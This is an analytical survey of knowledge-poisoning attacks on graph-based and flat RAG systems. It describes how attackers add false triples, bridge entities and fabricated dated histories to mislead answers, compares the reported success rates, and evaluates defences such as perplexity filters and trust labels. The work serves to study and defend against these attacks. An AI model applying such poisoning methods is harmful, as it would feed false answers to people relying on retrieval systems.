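*RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on such systems. The attacker can read the graph and add triples, but can't delete or change any. He knows the question but not its answer, and never sees the system's retriever, model or replies. To avoid attention, he uses only entities and relation types already in the graph. This rules out Vantry Assurance, so suppose the graph also contains Estover, the insurer of Dunmere Foundry.

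The attacker first has GPT-4 suggest five plausible wrong answers and matches them to names in the graph. For the question of who insures the builder of the Tarrow Bridge, one of these answers is Estover. The attacker then needs the relation path, the sequence of relation types that leads from the question's entity to an answer, which in this example is "built by" followed by "insured by". A general model could guess these two facts but not the labels this graph uses for them, so Zhao and colleagues use a smaller model trained on the shortest paths from the entities in questions to the known answers.

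Finally, the attacker follows every relation except the last through the real graph and uses the last relation to attach the false answer to the entity reached. The relation "built by" leads from the Tarrow Bridge to Calder Works, so the attacker adds (Calder Works, insured by, Estover). If the earlier steps exist in the graph, this takes only one false triple, however long the path is.

If the graph doesn't record who built the bridge, the attacker fills the gap with a random entity, which the paper calls a bridge entity. For example, the attacker could choose the River Ettle and add (Tarrow Bridge, built by, River Ettle) and (River Ettle, insured by, Estover). A person would see that this is absurd, but a retriever that follows relation types might still use these triples.

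The attacker can add four triples for each false answer, or 20 per question. The attacker also uses random entities when the real paths yield fewer than four triples. In the bridge example, a single usable path would supply only one triple per false answer, so the other three would have to come from random chains. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the real paths yielded too few triples.

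### Results on four systems

They attacked every test question in two public question sets based on Freebase, 1,628 in WebQSP and 3,531 in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). About two-thirds of WebQSP questions need one relation and the rest need two, while a fifth of CWQ questions need three or more. Each question came with its own extract of Freebase, averaging about 4,200 triples, so 20 false triples made up roughly 0.5% of an average extract.

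RoG and GCR retrieve paths, while SubgraphRAG and G-retriever retrieve a set of triples related to the question. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the answers for GCR and SubgraphRAG, and RoG and G-retriever used their own fine-tuned models. The table shows how often each system's first answer was correct, and how often its list of answers exactly matched the correct list, before and after the attack.

| System | First answer correct, WebQSP | Exact match, WebQSP | First answer correct, CWQ | Exact match, CWQ |
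|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 79.6% → 48.5% | 45.8% → 8.9% | 56.9% → 40.0% | 47.2% → 26.7% |
| GCR | 78.5% → 69.1% | 44.3% → 34.5% | 53.0% → 47.4% | 36.8% → 31.4% |
| SubgraphRAG | 76.7% → 66.2% | 51.3% → 27.5% | 53.9% → 46.3% | 41.6% → 32.9% |
| G-retriever | 64.5% → 59.6% | 31.9% → 25.9% | not tested | not tested |

The same number of random false triples did much less damage. RoG's first answer was correct less often, by 2 points on WebQSP and 5 on CWQ.

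Exact match fell furthest because the attack mostly adds wrong answers without removing the right ones. On WebQSP, RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%. For example, when asked which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office, RoG answered Spanish before the attack, and Italian, German, French and Spanish after it.

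RoG ranked one of the attacker's answers first for 43% of questions on both WebQSP and CWQ. SubgraphRAG did so for 19% of questions on WebQSP and 29% on CWQ, although it lost less accuracy on CWQ. Its correct first answers on CWQ fell by only 8 points, so unless the attack also corrected some mistakes, at least 21 of the 29 points came from questions it had already got wrong. GPT-4 chose the attacker's answers to be plausible, so some may have come first even without an attack, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened with the clean graph.

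### Which retrieval designs held up better

RoG did worst, but the test was unusually hard on it because the attacker planned relation paths with the same model that RoG uses to plan retrieval. Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack is still black-box because the attacker never observes the deployed system. But sharing the model gave the attacker a very good idea of which paths RoG would follow, and an attacker wouldn't have that advantage against a system with a private planning model.

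GCR also retrieves paths, but lost only 12% of its correct first answers on WebQSP, compared with 39% for RoG. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR benefits from having a general-purpose model choose the final answer. But when they gave RoG's retrieved paths to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that writes GCR's answers, correct first answers still fell by 44%, which suggests a different explanation.

GCR's advantage therefore probably comes from retrieval. RoG plans a sequence of relation types and collects every entity they lead to, which in the bridge example would be both Northmoor and Estover. In GCR, a model writes out complete paths, including the entities, and can favour Northmoor before the final model receives anything.

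RoG and SubgraphRAG each retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, so retrieval offered little protection. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG repeated a false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. G-retriever, which selects material by similarity and passes it to the model as vectors, lost only 8% of its correct first answers, but it had the fewest before the attack.

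RoG remained vulnerable with a stronger answering model. Correct first answers fell from 61.4% to 32.5% with GPT-4 and from 67.0% to 37.7% with DeepSeek-V3. These models are now old, and newer ones might handle conflicting triples better. Allowing more than four triples per false answer made little further difference.

### Earlier attacks on graph models

People attacked knowledge graphs before language models used them. Early attacks targeted embedding models, which assign a vector to each entity and relation and use the vectors to predict missing facts. In TransE, one such model, the vector for Calder Works plus the vector for "insured by" should be close to the vector for Northmoor.

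Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, calculated the direction in which moving an entity's vector would make a chosen fact look less plausible. They then scored each fact an attacker could add or delete by how far it would push the vector in that direction. On WN18, a graph of word meanings, deleting one fact per target reduced the share of targets that TransE ranked in its top ten from 70% to 26%. Adding six facts per target reduced it only to 53%. An attacker who can only add triples, like the one in *RAG Safety*, cannot use deletion, which had a larger effect with fewer changes.

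*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to queries with several steps, such as finding a treatment for the disease behind a symptom. The attacker has part of the graph and trains a copy of the system on it. He calculates which vectors would give the answer he wants, then searches for false facts that would produce roughly those vectors. In the medical test, false facts alone put the attacker's treatment in the top five for 86% of target queries, up from 10%.

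These methods don't transfer directly to a system whose language model reads triples as text. In an embedding model, a false fact shifts the vectors of nearby entities during training, so it can affect queries that never use it. A false triple can affect a language model only if the retriever selects it. Even then, the triple must read like a sensible answer, and a fact chosen for its effect on vectors may not. G-retriever is a partial exception because it passes retrieved triples through a neural network. Zhao and colleagues compared their attack only with random triples, so their results don't show how much less effective the older methods would be.

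### An owner who poisons his own graph

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of the harm false triples can do. It presents AURA, a scheme for companies worried about theft of their knowledge graphs. The owner adds false triples and attaches an encrypted flag to everything in the graph, true or false. The owner's system has the key and discards the false material after retrieval, but a thief's system passes it to the model.

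GragPoison picks relations that cover a known list of questions. An owner can't predict a thief's questions, so AURA tries to cover every relation in the graph. It looks for a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of entities that includes at least one end of each relation. Three entities (the Tarrow Bridge, Northmoor Mutual and Port Ansel) cover all 14 relations in the 15-entity community that contains Calder Works.

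For each chosen entity, AURA uses one model to propose false relations to existing entities and a language model to invent similar entities that copy the original's relations. It then keeps the candidate that most changes the answers to a set of sample questions.

Wang and colleagues tested AURA on four question sets with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama2-7B. In every combination, the system failed on between 94% and 96% of the questions it had answered correctly on the clean graph. Like *KEPo*'s conditional rate, this measure leaves out questions the system already got wrong.

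The definition of failure inflates the result, however, because GPT-4o judged only whether the new answer meant the same as the old one. A correct answer with a false item added therefore counted as a failure. In one example, the new answer added comedy to a film's correct genres, drama and thriller. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, 56.6% of the failures mixed correct and false items, 18.7% were refusals and only 24.7% were entirely wrong. Since the failure rate was 94.7%, about 23% of the questions previously answered correctly received an entirely wrong answer.

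Wang and colleagues added 252,145 false triples to a MetaQA graph with 134,741 true ones. Their basic system retrieved everything attached to the relevant entities, so it retrieved false material for every question.

AURA therefore shows how badly models perform when false triples surround almost every fact, but not how few false triples are enough to change their answers. In *DMI-RAG*, a poster proposing a defence, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) claim that corrupting even a small fraction of triples can change answers unnoticed. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence for this, at least for questions the attacker has chosen in advance.

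### Whether longer paths help the attacker

None of these studies isolates the effect of path length, and their results are inconsistent. In AURA's tests on MetaQA, the failure rate was already near its ceiling at 94.7% for one-step questions, and it rose only slightly, to 95.1% for two steps and 95.8% for three. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater chance of meeting a false triple on a longer path. But if each step had an independent 5.3% chance of escaping harm, almost no three-step questions would have survived, and 4.2% did.

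Xi and colleagues found that an extra step in a query could make an attack more or less effective, depending on the attacker's aim. Adding false facts put the attacker's answer in the top five for 37% of diagnosis queries and 86% of treatment queries, which are one step longer. When the aim was only to remove the correct answer, the attack lowered performance by 22 points on diagnosis queries and 10 on treatment queries. They attribute the difference to the graph, where each treatment is linked to about 16 diagnoses on average. Presumably this gives the attacker more places to attach a false treatment, but also leaves more true links in place. In their cyber-security graph, where most links are one-to-one, the extra step made little difference.

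In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, a path of any length needs only one false triple if the real graph already contains every step before the last. If the graph contains none of the steps, a three-step path needs three false triples, out of a limit of four. The attacker also has to predict which relation types the system will follow. An attacker who guesses each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get a three-step path right 51% of the time.

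A false answer may have no effect if it is off the expected path. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) showed the same problem with true answers in a system called GNN-RAG. They reworded CWQ questions without changing the answers, for example by reversing the order of the steps. Accuracy fell from 52.9% to 0.7%, although 74% of the retrieved subgraphs still contained the correct answer. With the original subgraphs restored, the system answered the reworded questions almost as well as before, which suggests that the new subgraphs often contained the answer without a usable route to it.

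### Access to the graph and access to documents

| Attack | What the attacker must read | What he must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, GragPoison | Nothing in the corpus | Any source that the system indexes |
| KEPo | The system's replies | Any source that the system indexes |
| TKPA, UKPA | The documents he edits | Those same documents |
| Zhao and colleagues | The graph | The graph, by adding triples |
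| AURA | The whole graph | The whole graph, as its owner |

Open graphs such as Wikidata come closest to the conditions that Zhao and colleagues assume. Anyone can read the graph, and adding triples is easier than deleting them, which often requires further permissions. But other people can also see the additions. Five false answers would give Calder Works six insurers, and the attack on the Bachelet question gave Chile five new languages, any of which a volunteer might notice. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of triples per false answer but always used five false answers, so they don't show how well a single, less conspicuous one would work. Because they edited stored extracts of Freebase, they also don't show how long false triples would last on a live site.

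A company's private graph is much harder to reach. Stealing a copy, the threat that AURA addresses, doesn't let the thief change the original. Poisoning the original would take an insider or an intruder with write access to the database. Data the company imports may be an easier route. Xi and colleagues point out that cyber-security graphs must quickly take in new threat reports from open sources, and that even carefully curated medical graphs increasingly draw on third-party datasets. An attacker could plant a false fact in one of these sources and wait for the company to import it.

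An attacker who can add either triples or text has more control with triples. He can attach Estover to the correct Calder Works node with the exact relation label the retriever looks for. With text, he depends on the extraction model to do both. But a bare triple contains no reason to prefer Estover to Northmoor, whereas a KEPo text can claim that Estover replaced Northmoor last year. This may be one reason why false triples so often produced mixed answers in both studies. Some graphs store dates and references with their facts, which could make false triples more persuasive, but neither study tests this.

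An attacker who writes triples directly into a graph that software has built from documents faces another difficulty. In Microsoft GraphRAG, the entity description of Calder Works and the summaries of its communities would still name only Northmoor until the operator regenerated them. When Wang and colleagues tested AURA on GraphRAG, they avoided this problem by supplying the triples as input to the indexing process, and measured failure rates of 92% to 93%. A relation written directly into the graph would also have no source chunk, so an operator who checked provenance could find it without knowing who really insures the firm.

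## Graph poisoning and text poisoning compared at the same budget

An attacker who can only plant documents must choose how to use a limited amount of text. PoisonedRAG uses it to write passages that each target one question, while GragPoison uses it to add false relations that are used in answering several questions. The claim that a graph amplifies poisoning can mean several things, and an attack can be stronger in one sense but weaker in another.

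### Three meanings of amplification

A graph might raise the attack's success rate on each question, let each planted text reach more questions, or let a small edit change more of the stored facts.

Suppose an attacker plants ten texts. In flat RAG, each text targets one question and succeeds 80% of the time, so the attacker gets eight wrong answers to ten questions. In graph-based RAG, each text creates a false relation that three questions depend on, but the attack succeeds on only half of them, so the attacker gets 15 wrong answers to 30 questions.

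wrong answers = texts × questions per text × success rate

The success rate falls from 80% against text to 50% against the graph, but the number of wrong answers almost doubles. This attacker would cause more wrong answers by poisoning the graph as long as the success rate there stayed above 27%.

Liang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. The table compares PoisonedRAG on flat RAG with GragPoison on Microsoft GraphRAG. GPT-4o wrote the poison, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The last two columns show the success rate divided by the amount of poison per question, assuming the flat test used the same PoisonedRAG texts as the graph test.

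| Question set | Success, flat RAG | Success, graph | Wrong answers per 1,000 tokens, flat RAG | Wrong answers per 1,000 tokens, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 89.2% | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Geographic | 71.6% | 76.1% | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Medical | 69.5% | 75.8% | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 96.4% | 7.0 | 8.3 |

An attack designed for the graph therefore does about as well per question as an ordinary attack on flat RAG, but it produces 18 to 57% more wrong answers for the same amount of text. This advantage depends on PoisonedRAG's use of five texts per question.

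GragPoison's success rate didn't increase on questions with more hops. On 130 three-hop MuSiQue questions, it succeeded 87.8% of the time and used 131.9 tokens per question, compared with 89.2% and 122.3 tokens on the main set, which had mostly two-hop questions.

Wen and colleagues report the clearest sign of amplification in the third sense. Their edits to one article coincided with the loss of more than five relations per changed word, although they had no clean rebuild of the graph for comparison. In flat RAG, an edit changes only the passage that contains it. Losing relations doesn't necessarily cause wrong answers, however, since many may concern facts that nobody asks about.

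### Both attacks on one index

When attacks are compared across papers, differences in systems, questions and scoring also affect the results. A master's thesis by He, dated November 2026, compares a text attack and a graph attack on the same LightRAG index, using the same questions and definition of success. Its hypotheses and statistical tests were pre-registered, meaning they were recorded before the first attack. One hypothesis was that the graph attack would succeed more often.

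The corpus was official guidance on UK building regulations and an accompanying manual. LightRAG divided it into 850 chunks, from which a DeepSeek model extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. DeepSeek also generated the answers, using LightRAG's hybrid mode, which combines graph retrieval with ordinary chunk retrieval and gives the model up to 20 chunks.

Of the 150 questions, 120 asked for numbers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The experiment poisoned half the questions at a time, in separate copies of the index, with five passages per target. In the text attack, each passage repeated the question and then stated a wrong value in the style of a regulation. The graph attack, adapted from GragPoison, chose an entity, such as hot water, that also appears in another part of the regulations, and added a competing relation that gave the rule a conflicting scope. Its passages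 did not repeat the question or claim to be more recent. Seven questions had no suitable relation to attack, and the thesis counts them as failures.

A response counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values, and was not a refusal. The system answered each question three times, and the attack had to succeed at least twice.

| | Text attack | Graph attack |
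|---|---|---|
| Questions attacked successfully, out of 150 | 33 (22.0%) | 22 (14.7%) |
| Responses without any correct value | 61.1% | 51.3% |
| Responses with the attacker's value instead | 24.2% | 17.5% |

(The last two rows are averages over individual responses. The text attack's figures cover all 150 questions, while the graph attack's leave out the seven it couldn't target.)

The result went against the registered prediction. Only the text attack succeeded on 20 of the questions, and only the graph attack succeeded on another nine. If the two attacks were equally effective, a split at least this favourable to text would occur about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but it misses the stricter 0.7% threshold that the thesis set to account for its seven main tests. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that graph poisoning is stronger, and it provides only moderate evidence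 that it is weaker.

The graph attack removed the correct value in about half of responses, and the text attack removed it ten percentage points more often, although the thesis describes the two rates as about equal. When the correct value was missing, the attacker's value replaced it 40% of the time in the text attack and 34% in the graph attack. More than half of the overall gap comes from the graph attack removing the correct value less often, and the rest from it replacing that value less often. Wording may explain the difference in replacement rates. The text attack states a wrong number as the rule, whereas the graph attack disputes where the rule applies, which could make the model drop the right number without adopting the wrong one.

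### What the comparison isolates

The two attacks reach the model in more similar ways than their names suggest. Both enter as documents, and LightRAG can retrieve both as chunks. The text attack also added more new relations to the graph than the graph attack did (7,186 versus 6,416). If those totals cover all the planted passages, each passage yielded nine or ten relations on average under either attack. Extraction therefore probably doesn't discard most PoisonedRAG-style text, though the totals don't show how many relations contained the false value.

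On LightRAG, Liang and colleagues found the opposite order, with GragPoison beating PoisonedRAG by 15 to 32 points on their four question sets. Different scoring explains little of the disagreement. They count any wrong answer as a success, which is close to counting responses without a correct value. On that measure, the text attacks score similarly, at 61% in the thesis and 57 to 63% in their study, but the graph attacks score 51% in the thesis and 77 to 95% in theirs.

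GragPoison's dated story about why the facts changed is a likely reason the two studies' results differ. In the ablations by Liang and colleagues, the dates added 18.3 points on average, the explanation for the change added 11.6, and the explicit statement that the old fact no longer held added 7. The thesis left out claims of recency to separate the effect of the graph from that of the story, and without them the false relation had no advantage over plain text. The two studies also used different models and subjects, so this explanation remains untested.

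The fixed budget also limits the comparison. Each target question received its own five passages, so the experiment measures success per question and doesn't test whether a graph lets the same text affect more questions.

A text attacker can also target more questions by using fewer passages on each, at a lower success rate per question. In the thesis, the average success rate of the text attack was 13.3% with one passage per question and 24.2% with five. The single passage already reached the model every time, and adding more raised the poison's share of the cited sources from about 22% to 42%. If those rates held for a longer list of questions, 750 passages would produce about 100 wrong answers at one passage per question and 36 at five.

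### Questions that share an entity

The graph attack might still have an advantage when several targets involve the same entity, since poison planted for one question could help with another. He later tested this by dividing the 143 questions that both attacks could target into two groups.

| Entity under attack | Questions | Text successes | Graph successes | Graph's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
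| Shared with another target | 60 | 11 | 9 | 3.3 points |
| Not shared | 83 | 20 | 13 | 8.4 points |

The graph attack trailed the text attack by less when targets shared an entity, as expected from GragPoison's logic. The gap was 5.1 points smaller, but the 95% interval runs from −8.9 to +19.2, so sharing could have helped the graph attack substantially, made no difference, or harmed it somewhat. The graph attack did not overtake the text attack in either group.

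In a smaller group that the thesis had specified in advance, 39 questions related through the same provisions, the graph attack succeeded on 11 questions and the text attack on 9. With so few questions, this difference could easily be chance, and questions that share a provision don't necessarily share the entity that the attack targets.

A better test would fix the total amount of poison instead of the amount per question. One version of the graph attack could share each false relation among several questions, and another could write a separate relation for each question. Any difference in their results would show the value of sharing.

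### The same poison with the graph switched off

A later run showed that the text attack works without a graph. It used LightRAG's naive mode, a form of flat RAG that retrieves chunks by similarity alone. On the 75 questions poisoned with five passages each, naive mode got 65 of the 71 it answered right on the clean index, but only 53 of 75 after poisoning. Accuracy on the other 75 questions barely changed.

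The figures from this run suggest that the graph might make poisoning worse, though the thesis doesn't use the run to judge this. With the same poisoned index and questions, 60% of responses in hybrid mode contained none of the correct values, so at most 40% can have been fully correct, compared with 71% in naive mode. Without poison, the two modes had similar accuracy.

The gap amounts to at least 23 questions. Restarting the server changed the outcome on up to 8 of 72 questions in another part of the study, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain all of it. However, each question was asked once in the naive run and three times in the hybrid run, and the runs were in different batches. Rerunning both modes in the same batch, with the same number of repeats, could show whether hybrid mode is more vulnerable. If it is, the reason may be that the same false claim reaches the model both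 as a chunk and as a graph description.

This result seems to contradict *KEPo*, where PoisonedRAG did much better on flat RAG than on LightRAG. The number of retrieved passages may explain part of the difference. If naive mode kept the setting of 20 chunks, five planted passages could fill only a quarter of the retrieved set, whereas they could fill all of it in a system that retrieves five. A flat system that retrieves many passages may therefore have some of the protection that other studies attribute to the graph.

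### Attacks designed for graphs also work on flat RAG

*KEPo* reports that GragPoison and KEPo are more effective in flat RAG than in graph-based RAG, which suggests that they don't exploit a weakness found only in graphs. The table gives average targeted success rates over the novels, the cancer guidelines and MuSiQue, and conditional rates, which exclude questions the system already got wrong.

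| Attack | Flat RAG | nano-GraphRAG, local search | Flat RAG, conditional | nano-GraphRAG, local search, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GragPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% | 74.3% | 48.6% |
| KEPo | 79.8% | 72.2% | 77.7% | 63.1% |
| KEPo with linked texts | 80.8% | 73.1% | 79.0% | 63.5% |

The paper tests five attacks, counting the two versions of KEPo separately, on three question sets and five graph configurations. In all 75 combinations, the attack did better on flat RAG.

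The choice of attack matters much more against a graph than against flat RAG. The average success rates of the five attacks lie within 1.3 points of one another on flat RAG, but range from 40.1% for PoisonedRAG to 73.1% for KEPo with linked texts in nano-GraphRAG's local search. Designing poison for a graph recovers most of the success that PoisonedRAG loses there, but doesn't raise success above what a simple attack reaches on flat RAG.

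The history that KEPo invents to support a false claim could persuade a model with or without a graph. A system without a graph passes that history to the model unchanged, whereas building a graph may separate the false claim from the explanation that makes it believable.

These comparisons measure success per question, so GragPoison could still reach more questions with the same text. They also cover only particular flat and graph configurations. The naive-mode results on building regulations show that another flat system might be harder to poison.

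### One document can replace a chain of facts

Multi-hop questions are the main reason to use a graph. An attacker can poison flat RAG on these questions by putting the whole false chain in one document, even though the true answer depends on several passages. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that does this.

AuthChain first has a language model identify what the question asks for, which entities it mentions and how they are related. The model then drafts a text that gives the false answer. A second prompt has the model check whether the draft covers every entity and relation in the question, and a third has it revise the draft if anything is missing. This took 1.3 rounds on average. Finally, the model adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

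They tested one such document per question on flat RAG, with Contriever retrieving five passages. The tests covered six answering models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and 100 questions from each of three datasets. The average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, scored 22 to 37 percentage points lower. These rates come from substring matching, which can overcount successes.

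The bridge example suggests why multi-hop questions offer little protection. Neither true source mentions the bridge, its builder and the insurer together. A planted document can mention all three and so match the question better than either true source. A graph can reduce this advantage by joining the true facts through Calder Works. *One Shot Dominance* doesn't test graph-based systems, so it is unclear how much less often AuthChain would succeed against one.

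### Traversal adds noise as well as evidence

Following links in a graph should help the system find the true trade notice, but it can also bring in irrelevant material. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this without an attacker, on medical questions from the benchmark that *KEPo* also uses. Graph systems such as LightRAG and HippoRAG found somewhat more of the evidence needed to answer the questions than flat RAG did, but the context they retrieved was less relevant, scoring 36.9 to 54.6% compared with 62.9% for flat RAG.

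They blame errors in building the graph. In one of their examples, a sentence saying that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity becomes a triple saying that he did. Extraction also handles each passage separately, so nothing reconciles relations that conflict across the corpus. Their own system extracts no relations and instead links entities to the sentences and passages that mention them, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in the older designs. However, other studies have also found that flat RAG beats many graph systems.

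Noise could help or hinder an attacker. A false relation attached to Calder Works can reach the model even if its wording barely resembles the question, and weak links give it more routes into the context. But irrelevant material also leaves less room for the poison. On the medical questions in *KEPo*, PoisonedRAG did far worse on the graph systems than on flat RAG, so poor relevance evidently didn't make that attack stronger, although the list-like answers may also have helped protect the graph systems.

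An experiment could measure the effect directly by planting a false fact at different distances from the entity in the question and recording how often it reaches the model. Repeating the test with a true fact would show whether traversal retrieves more false facts in particular or more facts of all kinds.

### How scoring changes the comparison

The studies use four main definitions of attack success. The table applies them to five invented responses to the question "Who insures the builder of the Tarrow Bridge?" The true answer is Northmoor Mutual, and the attacker wants the system to answer Vantry Assurance.

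| Response | Any wrong answer | Attacker's answer appears | Judge finds clear support for attacker's answer | Attacker's answer present, correct one absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantry insures it | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Northmoor did until last year, and Vantry does now | Success | Success | Success | Failure |
| Northmoor does, although one source names Vantry | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |
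| Estover does | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| The sources don't settle it | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| **Success rate** | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Liang and colleagues use the first definition for their main results. PoisonedRAG and AuthChain use the second, KEPo uses the third, and the paper by He uses the fourth. Different scorers could put the second response in different categories. It is also the kind of answer KEPo aims to produce, so the strictest definition would miss many of KEPo's successes.

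Refusals can reverse a comparison, depending on how attack success is defined. A system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of 100% if any response other than the correct answer counted as a success, and 0% if the attacker needed a particular answer. Refusals matter little for the two attacks on building regulations, because the undefended system rarely refused.

Random variation between responses also affects the success rate. In three attempts at each of the 150 questions, the text attack on building regulations never succeeded on 93, succeeded once on 24, twice on 14 and all three times on 19. It succeeded at least once on 38% of questions, at least twice on 22%, and every time on 13%. The 38% figure would matter most to an attacker who needs to mislead only one of many users.

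Errors that occur without an attack raise some attack rates more than others. Under the thesis's strict rule, none of the 450 responses from the clean index counted as a success, so these errors probably contributed very little to its attack rates. In *KEPo*, counting only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack widens the gap between flat RAG and nano-GraphRAG's local search, from 7.6 to 14.6 points for KEPo without linked texts. The unrestricted rate therefore makes the graph look more vulnerable relative to flat RAG than it is on those questions.

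Model judges can assess the meaning of a response better than a keyword search can, but they introduce errors of their own. He compared the strict rule with a model from xAI on 58 explanatory answers from both clean and poisoned runs. They agreed on 50 and split the other eight evenly, so each counted 42 answers as correct. Despite the equal totals, they gave different estimates of the harm done by the poison. Accuracy fell by 30 points between the clean and poisoned runs according to the rule, and by 23 points according to the judge.

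The judge in that test came from a different provider than the model that wrote the poison and the answers. In *KEPo*, GPT-4o both wrote the poison and judged the responses, which could bias the results if a model tends to favor its own writing.

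## Text filters, source checks and refusals

Most defences researchers have tried against graph poisoning come from work on flat RAG. They search the text for something strange, reword the user's question, or compare several answers to it. These methods do little against a planted sentence saying that Vantry Assurance insures Calder Works, because it is fluent, contains no instruction, and reads like an ordinary business fact. Checking where a text came from works much better, although this has been easier in tests so far than it would be in practice.

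### Looking for strange wording

A perplexity filter flags passages that a language model finds improbable. Such filters are usually measured by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the filter rates a random poison text as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Liang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against GragPoison and measured an AUC of 0.53 when GPT-4o wrote the poison and 0.68 when Llama did. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.54 on MuSiQue and 0.64 on HotpotQA for similar poison written by GPT-5-mini.

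Even 0.68 is too low to be useful. To catch 80% of the Llama texts, the filter had to flag 60% of the clean ones. At these rates, in a corpus with 10,000 clean passages and 50 planted ones, an operator would have to search 6,040 flagged passages to find 40 planted ones, and the other ten would get through.

It is unclear how Liang and colleagues calculated their scores, since the "model" they name, cl100k_base, is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign probabilities. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues used an actual language model (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) and got much the same result, so the conclusion probably holds. Perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is, so a true notice about an obscure insurer could easily score as more suspicious than a false one about a famous one.

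*KEPo* tests two defences against hidden commands. Prompt detection removes retrieved text that contains orders or off-topic phrases, while instruction ignoring adds a system-level instruction that overrides any orders in the retrieved text. KEPo's invented histories contain no orders. In tests on the system the paper labels GraphRAG, apparently with global search, prompt detection lowered the attack success rate from 41.6% to 41.0% on the novels and from 43.3% to 42.9% on the cancer guidelines. Instruction ignoring lowered each rate by 0.1 or 0.2 points. At least 98.6% of the poison tokens remained after every defence. *KEPo* reports no defence results for local search, where the undefended attack succeeded far more often.

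Text filters have even less to detect in edited documents, because nearly all of the wording is the original author's. This may be why existing defences missed the edits by Wen and colleagues. Fact-checking may not help either, because an edit that changes "the company" to a vaguer phrase can break a link in the graph without stating anything false. To catch planted falsehoods, a fact-checker needs an independent source, but Liang and colleagues point out that graph-based systems often hold private, specialised documents that a public source such as Wikipedia can't verify.

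### Rewording the question and using the model's own knowledge

Question paraphrasing defends against poisoned text that copies the expected question. The system rewrites each question before retrieval, so the copied wording matches it less closely. Another defence relaxes the prompt that restricts the model to the retrieved evidence, so that the model can also use what it learned in training. Liang and colleagues tested both defences against GragPoison, averaging the paraphrasing results over five GPT-4o rewrites of each question.

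| Question set | No defence | Paraphrased question | Model's own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 91.1% | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| Geographic | 81.1% | 81.1% | 78.9% |
| Medical | 83.5% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Cyber-security | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.3% |

Any faithful paraphrase of the bridge question must name the Tarrow Bridge and ask about insurance, so local search will select much the same entities and collect the same false relation. Paraphrasing counters poisoned text that copies the question's wording, but graph construction has already removed most of the benefit an attacker gets from copying.

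The model's own knowledge helped most on the medical questions, perhaps because medicine is well covered in training data. That knowledge can't help with a private firm's insurance contract that the model has never seen, and it may be out of date on recent changes. Liang and colleagues didn't instruct the model to check the evidence against what it knew, so they tested a weak version of this defence.

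Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues repeated both tests on Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, with 300 questions each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so the ASR without a defence is 100% by construction. Paraphrasing left the ASR between 90.3% and 100%, and allowing the model to use its own knowledge left it between 96.3% and 100%. Some of the recovered answers may not be due to the defence, because asking the same questions again could also have corrected a few wrong answers.

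### Comparing answers and asking for confidence

If the prompt contains conflicting true and false evidence, the model may give different answers on different attempts. Liang and colleagues generated three answers to each question from the same retrieved context, at a temperature of 0.3, and had a language model check whether their reasoning agreed. This check prevented roughly 10% of attacks on the geographic and medical sets and was ineffective on the cyber-security set.

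Repeated answers to a question disagree only if the evidence for each answer is about equally strong. GragPoison tries to make the false relation rank higher and sound more current, and when it succeeds, the model can reach the same wrong answer by the same reasoning every time. Answers varied more in He's building-regulations experiment, where the text attack succeeded in at least one of three runs on 57 questions but in all three on only 19. Disagreement might have exposed the attack on many of the other 38 questions, but an operator would still have needed a way to tell which answer was right.

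The model's stated confidence is no better as a filter. In a later run, He asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to 95% of its answers on the clean index and 75% on the poisoned one. On the questions the attacker targeted, 134 answers received the top rating, and only 11.9% of those were correct. A rule that warned users about low-confidence answers would have missed nearly all the serious errors.

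### Trust labels

Liang and colleagues had much more success when they told the model which sources to trust. They added a score to the text of every corpus entry, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones, and then ran GragPoison on MuSiQue. The attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

The labels may have worked better than those figures suggest, because they count every wrong answer, including ordinary mistakes. If the system would have got 30% of the questions wrong without an attack, the labels cut the share of otherwise correct answers that the attack spoiled from about 85% to 22%.

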